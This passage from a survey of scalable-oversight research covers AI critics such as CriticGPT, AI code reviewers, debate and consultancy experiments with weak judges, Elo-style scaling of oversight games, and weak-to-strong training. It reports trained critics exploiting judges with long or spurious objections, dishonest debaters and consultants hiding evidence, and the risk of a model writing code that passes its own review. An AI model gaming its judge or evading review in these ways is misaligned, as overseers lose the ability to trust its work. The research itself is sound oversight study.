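CriticGPT found far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. Evaluators who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human one in more than 80% of comparisons. They preferred CriticGPT's critique in 63% of cases when the errors were ones that ChatGPT had made naturally and an earlier contractor had noticed. The 63% figure is probably closer to ordinary use, although errors that a person has already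 found tend to be easier to spot.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' poor results mainly to short reviews, and then to unfamiliar software libraries and difficult bugs. They think some programmers could beat the model, but the reviewers were contractors typical of the people who supervised ChatGPT.

The model's critiques also contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people's did. This is partly a matter of length, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust the balance by generating 28 partial and complete critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

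reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but raise more false alarms. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training labels. Finding out would have required collecting data and training separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

A person can improve on this trade-off by removing false complaints. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments and sometimes added their own. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote much more complete critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and had fewer false complaints. Unlike many of the assisted participants described earlier, these contractors improved on the model's work, though mainly by removing its mistakes.

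The critic also found problems in ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. But the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the contractors had just read an argument against them. The comparison shows that the critic is useful for choosing which answers to re-examine, though it is weaker evidence of how much a critique improves judgement of the same answer.

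The researchers did not train a model on labels produced with the critic's help. They warn that a critic could replace some human biases with new, consistent ones, which would be worse for training than random mistakes. The programs in the study were also short, while serious bugs in real software can involve many files.

### When a critic makes decisions worse

An invented example shows why false alarms matter. A reviewer has to approve or reject 1,000 programs, 200 of which are faulty. Without help, the reviewer rejects half of the faulty programs and 5% of the sound ones. A critic reports a problem in 80% of the faulty programs and a nonexistent problem in 30% of the sound ones. The critic therefore raises 160 real alarms and 240 false ones.

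With the critic, the reviewer checks every alarm and confirms 90% of the real ones. The reviewer reviews programs without an alarm the same way as before. The outcome then depends on how many false alarms the reviewer believes.

| How the reviewer works | Faulty programs approved | Sound programs rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| With the critic, believes 10% of false alarms | 36 | 52 | 88 |
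| With the critic, believes 50% of false alarms | 36 | 148 | 184 |
| Rejects whatever the critic flags and approves the rest | 40 | 240 | 280 |

A reviewer who believes more than about 32% of the critic's false alarms makes more wrong decisions with the critic than without it, even though the critic finds most of the faults.

The result also depends on how common faults are. If only 20 of the 1,000 programs are faulty, the careful reviewer in the second row approves about 4 faulty programs instead of 10, but rejects about 64 sound ones instead of 49. This is worse overall if both mistakes are equally harmful, but better if a faulty program could delete a customer's data.

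Experiments with models as reviewers suggest similar conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge a strong model's answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, reducing the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairings are few, but a developer could test for both conditions before using a critic.

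### Dividing ratings between people and a model

Google DeepMind's fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* used people's ratings only where the AI rater was unsure. It covered 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its final rating was the most common judgement, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that rating.

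The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Having people rate these sentences instead raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was small because these were only 15% of all the sentences, and people got about 30 more of them right than the AI did.

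The researchers then tested nine kinds of help, each with a separate group of people. On the low-confidence sentences, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help. Only one kind of help improved this significantly, to 73.3%. It showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did no harm when the verdict was wrong.

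When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to as much as 86% if the AI was right. If it was wrong, they did significantly worse than without help, so there was no reliable gain overall. People also over-relied on the AI in this way when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers had warned participants that the information might be misleading. Showing people two opposing arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right, perhaps because people ignored both.

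With evidence and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% in an earlier round. Part of this two-point gain may come from practice, since many of the raters had more experience by the later round. By a third round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer helped raters, and help that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them worse. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the help is still useful.

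Later work suggests that fact-checking was a favourable case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining human and AI judgements gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, which limits what any combination can gain.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks with more room for improvement. They collected 3,957 items, including deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents, and excluded tasks on which current models did well. The majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On another 12.7%, Sonnet was wrong but the majority was right, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

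None of the methods came close to this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with a model. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, the pairs scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. The confidence scores did not identify the model's mistakes reliably enough.

Help from the models made people less accurate on the items that mattered most, the ones the models got wrong. In one method, Sonnet gave people three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. Their accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy barely changed,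 because people did better on the items the models got right. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

These comparisons were not randomised, and some of the assistants lacked the web search that the models had when answering alone. Shi and colleagues also did not test help that shows only evidence, which had worked best in the Google DeepMind study. But their results illustrate why a developer should measure accuracy separately on the cases a model gets wrong. A supervisor who agrees with the model more often can have higher average accuracy while correcting fewer of its mistakes.

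### Code reviewers in daily use

AI developers now use critics on their own software. Programmers usually propose changes to shared code in a pull request, which colleagues review before the change takes effect. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reviews every pull request at OpenAI. CriticGPT reviewed only short programs, but this model can read the whole codebase and run code. That access helped it find more of the serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

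Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs, because programmers stop reading a tool that raises too many false alarms. A comment is worth making if the following is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking it takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. On average, a comment that is 70% likely to be correct then saves 26 minutes (42 − 10 − 6), and one that is 20% likely to be correct wastes 14 minutes (12 − 10 − 16 = −14). In training, where no person has to read the comments, OpenAI prefers checks that catch as many errors as possible, even if they raise more false alarms.

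Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but programmers may also change code that had no bug or ignore a comment that was right. In a talk about the project, Trębacz described dismissing comments on her own code and realising only after investigating for an hour that the reviewer had been correct.

Anthropic has a similar system, which it runs on nearly all of its pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that several agents look for bugs and check one another's findings, and a person still decides whether to approve the change. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which is very low for a critic, though they may not mark every false alarm. Anthropic put more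 weight on finding bugs than OpenAI did. O'Reilly reports that Anthropic's team plotted how thorough the review was against how many bugs it found, and chose the most thorough version. A review costs $15 to $25 on average.

These figures don't show how many bugs the reviewers miss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) comes closer to measuring this with a retrospective test, in which automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real improvement, since the existing checks had missed all of these bugs, but the rest would still have reached users.

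Missed bugs become more dangerous if people treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. In the invented example with 200 faulty programs, suppose a different critic never raises a false alarm but finds only 40% of the faults. A reviewer who stops reading the programs it passes will approve 120 faulty ones, compared with 100 when working alone. Trębacz said people at OpenAI were already starting to rely on the reviewer in this way, although the number of bugs getting through had not become a prominent problem. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers often worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. Developers who used AI for reviews did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of code.

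At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, or learn to write code that passes its own review. Trębacz and colleagues checked for this by comparing the reviewer's comments on code written by people and by the model. Programmers acted on 53% of the comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written entirely by the model. The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on the model's own code. But the rates cover only comments the reviewer made, so they don't count bugs that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing.

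## Tests of debate with judges weaker than the debaters

A critic can be wrong too, and the person reading its complaint may be unable to tell. One remedy is to let the model that wrote the answer reply to the complaint, let the critic reply to that, and continue until the disagreement comes down to something the person can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to argue this way. Researchers have since run many such debates with judges who know less than the debaters or reason less well.

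### The game and the argument for it

Two models see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of a great many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters always make their strongest point, its result is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

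The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues use prime counting to illustrate how this could let a weak judge supervise a strong debater. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169, and the judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if hers add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after about ten rounds she is defending a claim about one number, for example that 529 is prime. The judge finds that 529 = 23 × 23, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 168, Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

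A judge limited to polynomial time can check the answers to problems in the class NP when somebody supplies a proof. With two ideal debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. But the original theory let the honest debater do an exponential amount of computation, which no real model can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater wins with only a polynomial amount, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially more. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described another difficulty, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater builds a long, complicated chain of reasoning and the honest one cannot find a short, simple reply.

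The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the right digit, and the other had to commit in advance to a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the lying debater could change its claim during the game, the judge's accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%.

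### Consultancy and two kinds of weak judge

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert, to measure what the second debater contributes. A coin toss decides whether this consultant defends the right answer or the wrong one. Michael and colleagues call this a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound truthful whether or not it is. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge, though an ordinary assistant is not wrong half the time. As Sudhir and colleagues objected, the coin toss by itself gives debate an advantage.

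Experimenters make the judge weaker than the debaters in one of two ways. They hide information from the judge, usually a text that only the debaters can read, or they have a small model judge larger ones that are given the same problem. Irving and colleagues suggested hiding information in 2018, when models were still worse than people at most tasks, and described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Debate has worked much better in tests with hidden information.

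### Judges who cannot see the text

Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test also given to Bowman's participants. Nineteen people, most of them students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. After every round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and could stop or accept a small penalty to continue.

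*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used the same kind of question with language models as debaters. Debates lasted three rounds, and transcripts were limited to 900 words so that neither protocol had the advantage of giving the judge more to read. The strongest debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. Some judges were models, and 21 were people.

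| Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges who guessed would be right 50% of the time. With human debaters, the advantage of debate was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers added consultancy and AI debaters only partway through the project, so the conditions are not perfectly comparable. With GPT-4, judges were no more accurate in debate than in consultancy, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When a consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time if the consultant was human and 87% of the time if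 it was GPT-4. When GPT-4 defended the correct answer, they were right only 74% of the time.

In both studies, better arguers made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In one, replacing GPT-4 with skilled people as the arguers raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they selected for more persuasive arguments. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one, even with judges whose preferences were not used in the selection. This is the most encouraging result for debate, because the researchers selected for persuasiveness without using reference labels.

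The judges' mistakes had different causes in the two protocols. In 52% of the consultancies they judged wrongly, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and no opponent could quote it. In 46% of the debates they judged wrongly, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in the story, and in a third, the judge stopped after one round or right after changing their mind. More skilled debaters and simple rules could reduce the mistakes in debates, whereas a more skilled consultant would hide evidence better. However, judges remained overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

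Earlier debates on the same questions had not helped people. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) recounts how Michael's group explained the difference. The earlier debates were short, and judges could not ask questions. The judges also had a brief look at the story themselves, which made them less dependent on the debaters.

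None of these judges had an opinion about the stories beforehand. Irving and colleagues had worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. It analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, judged by people who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Both groups were more accurate after debates, but those with mainstream views benefited more. Among mainstream judges who were wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose about twice as much with consultancy as with debate (20.0% compared with 9.9%).

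### Judges who can see the whole problem

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Weaker models judged stronger ones and, for comparison, also answered the questions without help. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had mixed results compared with the judge working alone, and on some tasks it made the judge less accurate.

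This is probably because hidden text makes part of the judge's job easier. In a question about a story, the judge lacks a fact that one genuine quotation can supply. The dishonest debater can't invent quotations, and the honest debater will produce any that the dishonest one leaves out. In a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning. A debate gives the judge more reasoning, which helps little if it can't tell valid steps from invalid ones. So some of the gain in the hidden-text experiments comes from finding evidence, which a search tool might also do, rather than from better checking.

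Elasky and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments for the harder case, and found that a critic helped three of five judges. The experiments measured the quality of the training labels a judge would supply for 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. One model proposes a solution and defends it. The critic, another copy of the same model, chooses whether to agree, so neither copy has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, which avoids the unfairness of assigning it an answer by coin toss.

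The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but gets a macro-F1 of 41%. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what it was told.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking (without → with critic) |
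|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Whether debate helped depended on the critic's lead over the judge. The judge's own ability at the task did not predict where debate helped. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59.0% of the programming problems and did not. It was also not enough for a debater to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since this was true of all five debaters, including the two that did not help as critics.

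The gains also depend on the prompt. Simpler instructions for the judge shrank the first gain in the table from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because they improved the judge's results without a critic. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so the critic contributed more than extra computation.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Where debate helped, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges of full debates 94% to 99% of the time. This fits poorly with the theory, in which much of the benefit should come from the replies. A developer who only wants a label for a finished answer could ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate.

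### Cooperation instead of debate

A debater who realises that the opponent is right has no way to say so without losing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a format in which both models aim for the correct answer. After reading each other's arguments, the models look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then reads it and decides.

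Jiang and colleagues chose 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker than the experts whose arguments they read. As a further comparison, some judges read arguments that the two experts had written without seeing each other's.

| Judge's accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
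|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the better expert | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Judges did far better with debate than alone, but only because debate narrowed their choice. A judge alone had to choose among all the options, while guessing between two experts' answers, one of which is right, gives 50%. Judges did better reading separate arguments than reading a debate, and cooperation was better on average than either. However, a judge who always trusted Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2 would have done slightly better than one who used the cooperative format.

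The format changes what the judge's ability is worth. In simplified form, the judge's accuracy is

P(experts agree on the right answer) + q × P(experts still disagree),

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of an open disagreement. In a debate the experts never agree, so accuracy is simply q. Suppose that with cooperation they settle on the right answer in 60% of cases, settle on a wrong one in 36%, and stay divided in 4%. A judge who can only guess (q = 0.5) then scores 62% instead of 50%. A judge who would pick the right side of 80% of debates scores about 63%, and so loses 17 points.

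The experiment shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while two stronger tiers of judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. The experts reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o mini accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. It therefore provided little supervision, much like the judge in the OpenTrust protocol, who always believes the agent. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and argue in good faith. They also left out questions on which both experts started with the same wrong answer, so correlated errors could not lower accuracy in this test.

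### Success rates as the gap widens

Most experiments compare one or two pairs of models, which makes it hard to say what will happen as models pull further ahead of their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and give each side an Elo rating, as in chess. Under the usual formula, a player who is 400 points behind wins with probability

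1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11, or about 9%.

Each side has a rating for the particular game as well as a general rating, because general ability does not translate directly into skill at supervising or at evading supervision. The game rating rises in a straight line with the general rating but is flat at both ends. At the bottom, a model is too weak to play at all, and at the top, extra ability no longer helps. Engels and colleagues checked this relationship on a version of Nim, a simple mathematical game, and then fitted it to four games about oversight: debate; Mafia, a party game with hidden roles; a search for flaws that the opponent has hidden in code; and a simulated conflict.

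They then calculated how often oversight succeeds when it proceeds in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the simulated conflict. All four rates fall further when the system at the top is stronger. These rates come from fitted curves and a theory of how the steps combine, so they are better evidence of the ranking and direction than of how any real chain of models would perform.

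### Debate as a source of training labels

The debaters described so far were people or existing language models following instructions, except in the digit game, where a search procedure picked the pixels. Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments but did not train the debaters. But Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models, and a protocol that works with prompted models might fail once training rewards them for fooling the judge.

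Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to debate by having it argue against copies of itself about QuALITY stories and learn from the judge's preferences. Judges became more accurate when the debaters had learned to win. But the debaters had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could not see the story.

Debate can also improve the labels used to train a separate student. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) has two prompted models argue for and against an answer to a science question. A weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and a strong student trains on the labels. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained the weak supervisors to use arguments from strong debaters, and combined several supervisors because long arguments easily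 confused a single one. They report that the resulting students did better on the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. In both methods the labels are finished before the student starts training, so the student cannot adapt to the judge's weaknesses.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate under that pressure. It trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version, the model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic and argues against the solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favor the solution, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Neither version used reference answers in training.

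Without the critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less reliable and the share of correct solutions fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on reference answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important than the two extra points. A developer without reference labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

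The researchers report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, which is (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). They measure the gap from the performance of the model trained without debate, whereas Burns and colleagues measured it from the supervisor's own performance. The judge solved 66.7% of these problems itself, so by Burns and colleagues' definition the PGR would be about 0.76 with debate and 0.56 without it. Most of the improvement over the supervisor did not require debate, at least at the peak.

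Debate was also slower to train, and it worked only after some adjustment. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored longer ones. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but it also cut short some explanations that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate probably produces a critic that exploits the judge by default. This failure can at least be detected without reference labels, because if a critic wins against nearly every solution, the judge is obviously not deciding on the merits.

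When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the model learned to exploit it faster, but adding a round in which the author answers the critic offset this. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals when labelling finished answers. The two results are compatible, because a reply that rarely changes a verdict may still discourage a critic in training from raising objections that the author can easily refute.

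Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues from the same year, with worse results. The trained model solved more problems, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections. The problems were easier, and the model could already solve most of them, so its developers had limited how long it could reason. The two experiments differ in models, problems and limits on the critic, so it is not yet clear which outcome is typical. Both used mathematics, where a judge can at least attempt the problem itself, but even there judges can ignore good objections. When Kenton and colleagues used the reference answers to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth, the critic learned only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent and too hard to persuade.

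## Experiments that train a strong model on a weak model's labels

Critiques and debates are meant to improve the labels before a student model learns from them. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a more capable student on a small model's uncorrected labels and measured how far it could surpass its supervisor. Because the small model takes the place of a human supervisor, the experiment needs no human participants and works for any task with known answers. Many groups have therefore repeated and varied it since 2023.

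### The procedure and the hypothesis behind it

The models were pretrained relatives of GPT-4 that had no further training as assistants. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For each task, the researchers went through four steps:

1. They split the training examples in half and fine-tuned a small model on the reference labels for one half. This model became the weak supervisor.
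2. The supervisor labelled the other half. On questions with two possible answers, its labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a statement is correct.
3. They fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on reference labels to find the strong ceiling.

They then tested all three models on new questions and calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR).

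Burns and colleagues expect the student to do better than its supervisor because the labels only have to indicate which of the things the student learned in pretraining it should apply, not teach it the task. Researchers call this eliciting the model's knowledge.

Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and gets most sarcastic reviews wrong because it mainly looks for words of praise. A large model trained on these labels could learn to call a review positive if it contains words of praise, which fits every label, including the wrong ones. Or it could learn to call a review positive if the reviewer liked the film. This rule fits fewer of the labels, but a large model already has a good grasp of it from pretraining and may therefore learn it first. EleutherAI compares this to Bayesian reasoning, in which the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule but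 the student starts with a higher prior probability on the true one. With unlimited data the evidence would outweigh the prior, and Burns and colleagues expect that the student would then copy its supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of zero. The hypothesis therefore depends on stopping training early enough.

### Results by task

The researchers used three kinds of task. For the first, they turned 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into questions with two possible answers. In the second, the model read the moves of a chess game and had to write the best next move. The third was reward modelling, for which they used the preference data that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

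| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | ChatGPT reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with plain training | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | From near 0% to above 40% | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Effect of a larger student on PGR | Rises | Falls | Little change |
| Most successful change to the training | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Unsupervised fine-tuning |

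In almost every combination of models and tasks, the student did better than its supervisor. But the gain varied greatly and was smallest on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly on models more capable than people unless researchers improve it. They could not explain why the gains were so much larger on the language tasks than on reward modelling.

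The chess results also show that weak labels can do harm. The pretraining data included many chess games, so the larger models could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors suppressed this knowledge in some students, leaving them worse at the puzzles than they were before.

Students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training examples. The student had not seen any example twice, so it must have been learning the supervisor's pattern of errors rather than memorising individual examples. Using reference labels to choose the best moment to stop gave a PGR on language tasks about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out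 examples, which doesn't require reference labels, captured only about a third of this gain.

Large students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than small students did, which is surprising because a large model can in principle fit any set of labels more closely. Large models may have a better grasp of the true answers and so find them easier to learn than the mistakes. It may also be that a small model's odd mistakes are hard for another model to predict, in which case the result would be less reassuring about human supervisors.

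Another test suggests that the models' knowledge was easy to elicit on some of the tasks. On seven language datasets, the researchers put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The largest models did about as well on many of these tasks as they did after fine-tuning on reference labels. This supports the elicitation hypothesis, but it also makes these tasks an easy test of it.

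### Three changes to the training

The most successful change on the language tasks was the auxiliary confidence loss, which lets the student trust its own judgement where it disagrees with the supervisor. A loss is the quantity that training reduces. Let f(x) be the student's probability that the answer to question x is "yes", and let w(x) be the supervisor's. The student's own verdict, v(x), is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

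L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), v(x)),

where CE(p, y) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the prediction p equals the target y. The weight α determines how much the student's own verdict counts. Because the cross-entropy is linear in y, the formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single target,

(1 − α) × w(x) + α × v(x).

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. Plain training moves the student towards 30%. With a threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, which is 65%, so the student becomes less confident but keeps its answer. With α = 0.75, the target is 82.5%, and the student becomes slightly more confident. Once α reaches 0.5, no single label can move the student across the threshold, however certain the supervisor is. The researchers therefore increased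 α from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student could first learn the task from the labels. The final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. Burns and colleagues report that a GPT-4 model trained this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performs between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The student improved mainly because it copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. With small students the method did slightly worse than plain training, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

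The method also relies on knowing what share of the answers are correct, which a developer may not know. The researchers had balanced the datasets, so they adjusted the threshold to make the student's verdict "yes" for exactly half of each batch of examples. This made little difference in most cases but helped considerably in a few. A developer who doesn't know the share would have to estimate it from the weak labels. The approach is also hard to apply to tasks with many possible answers.

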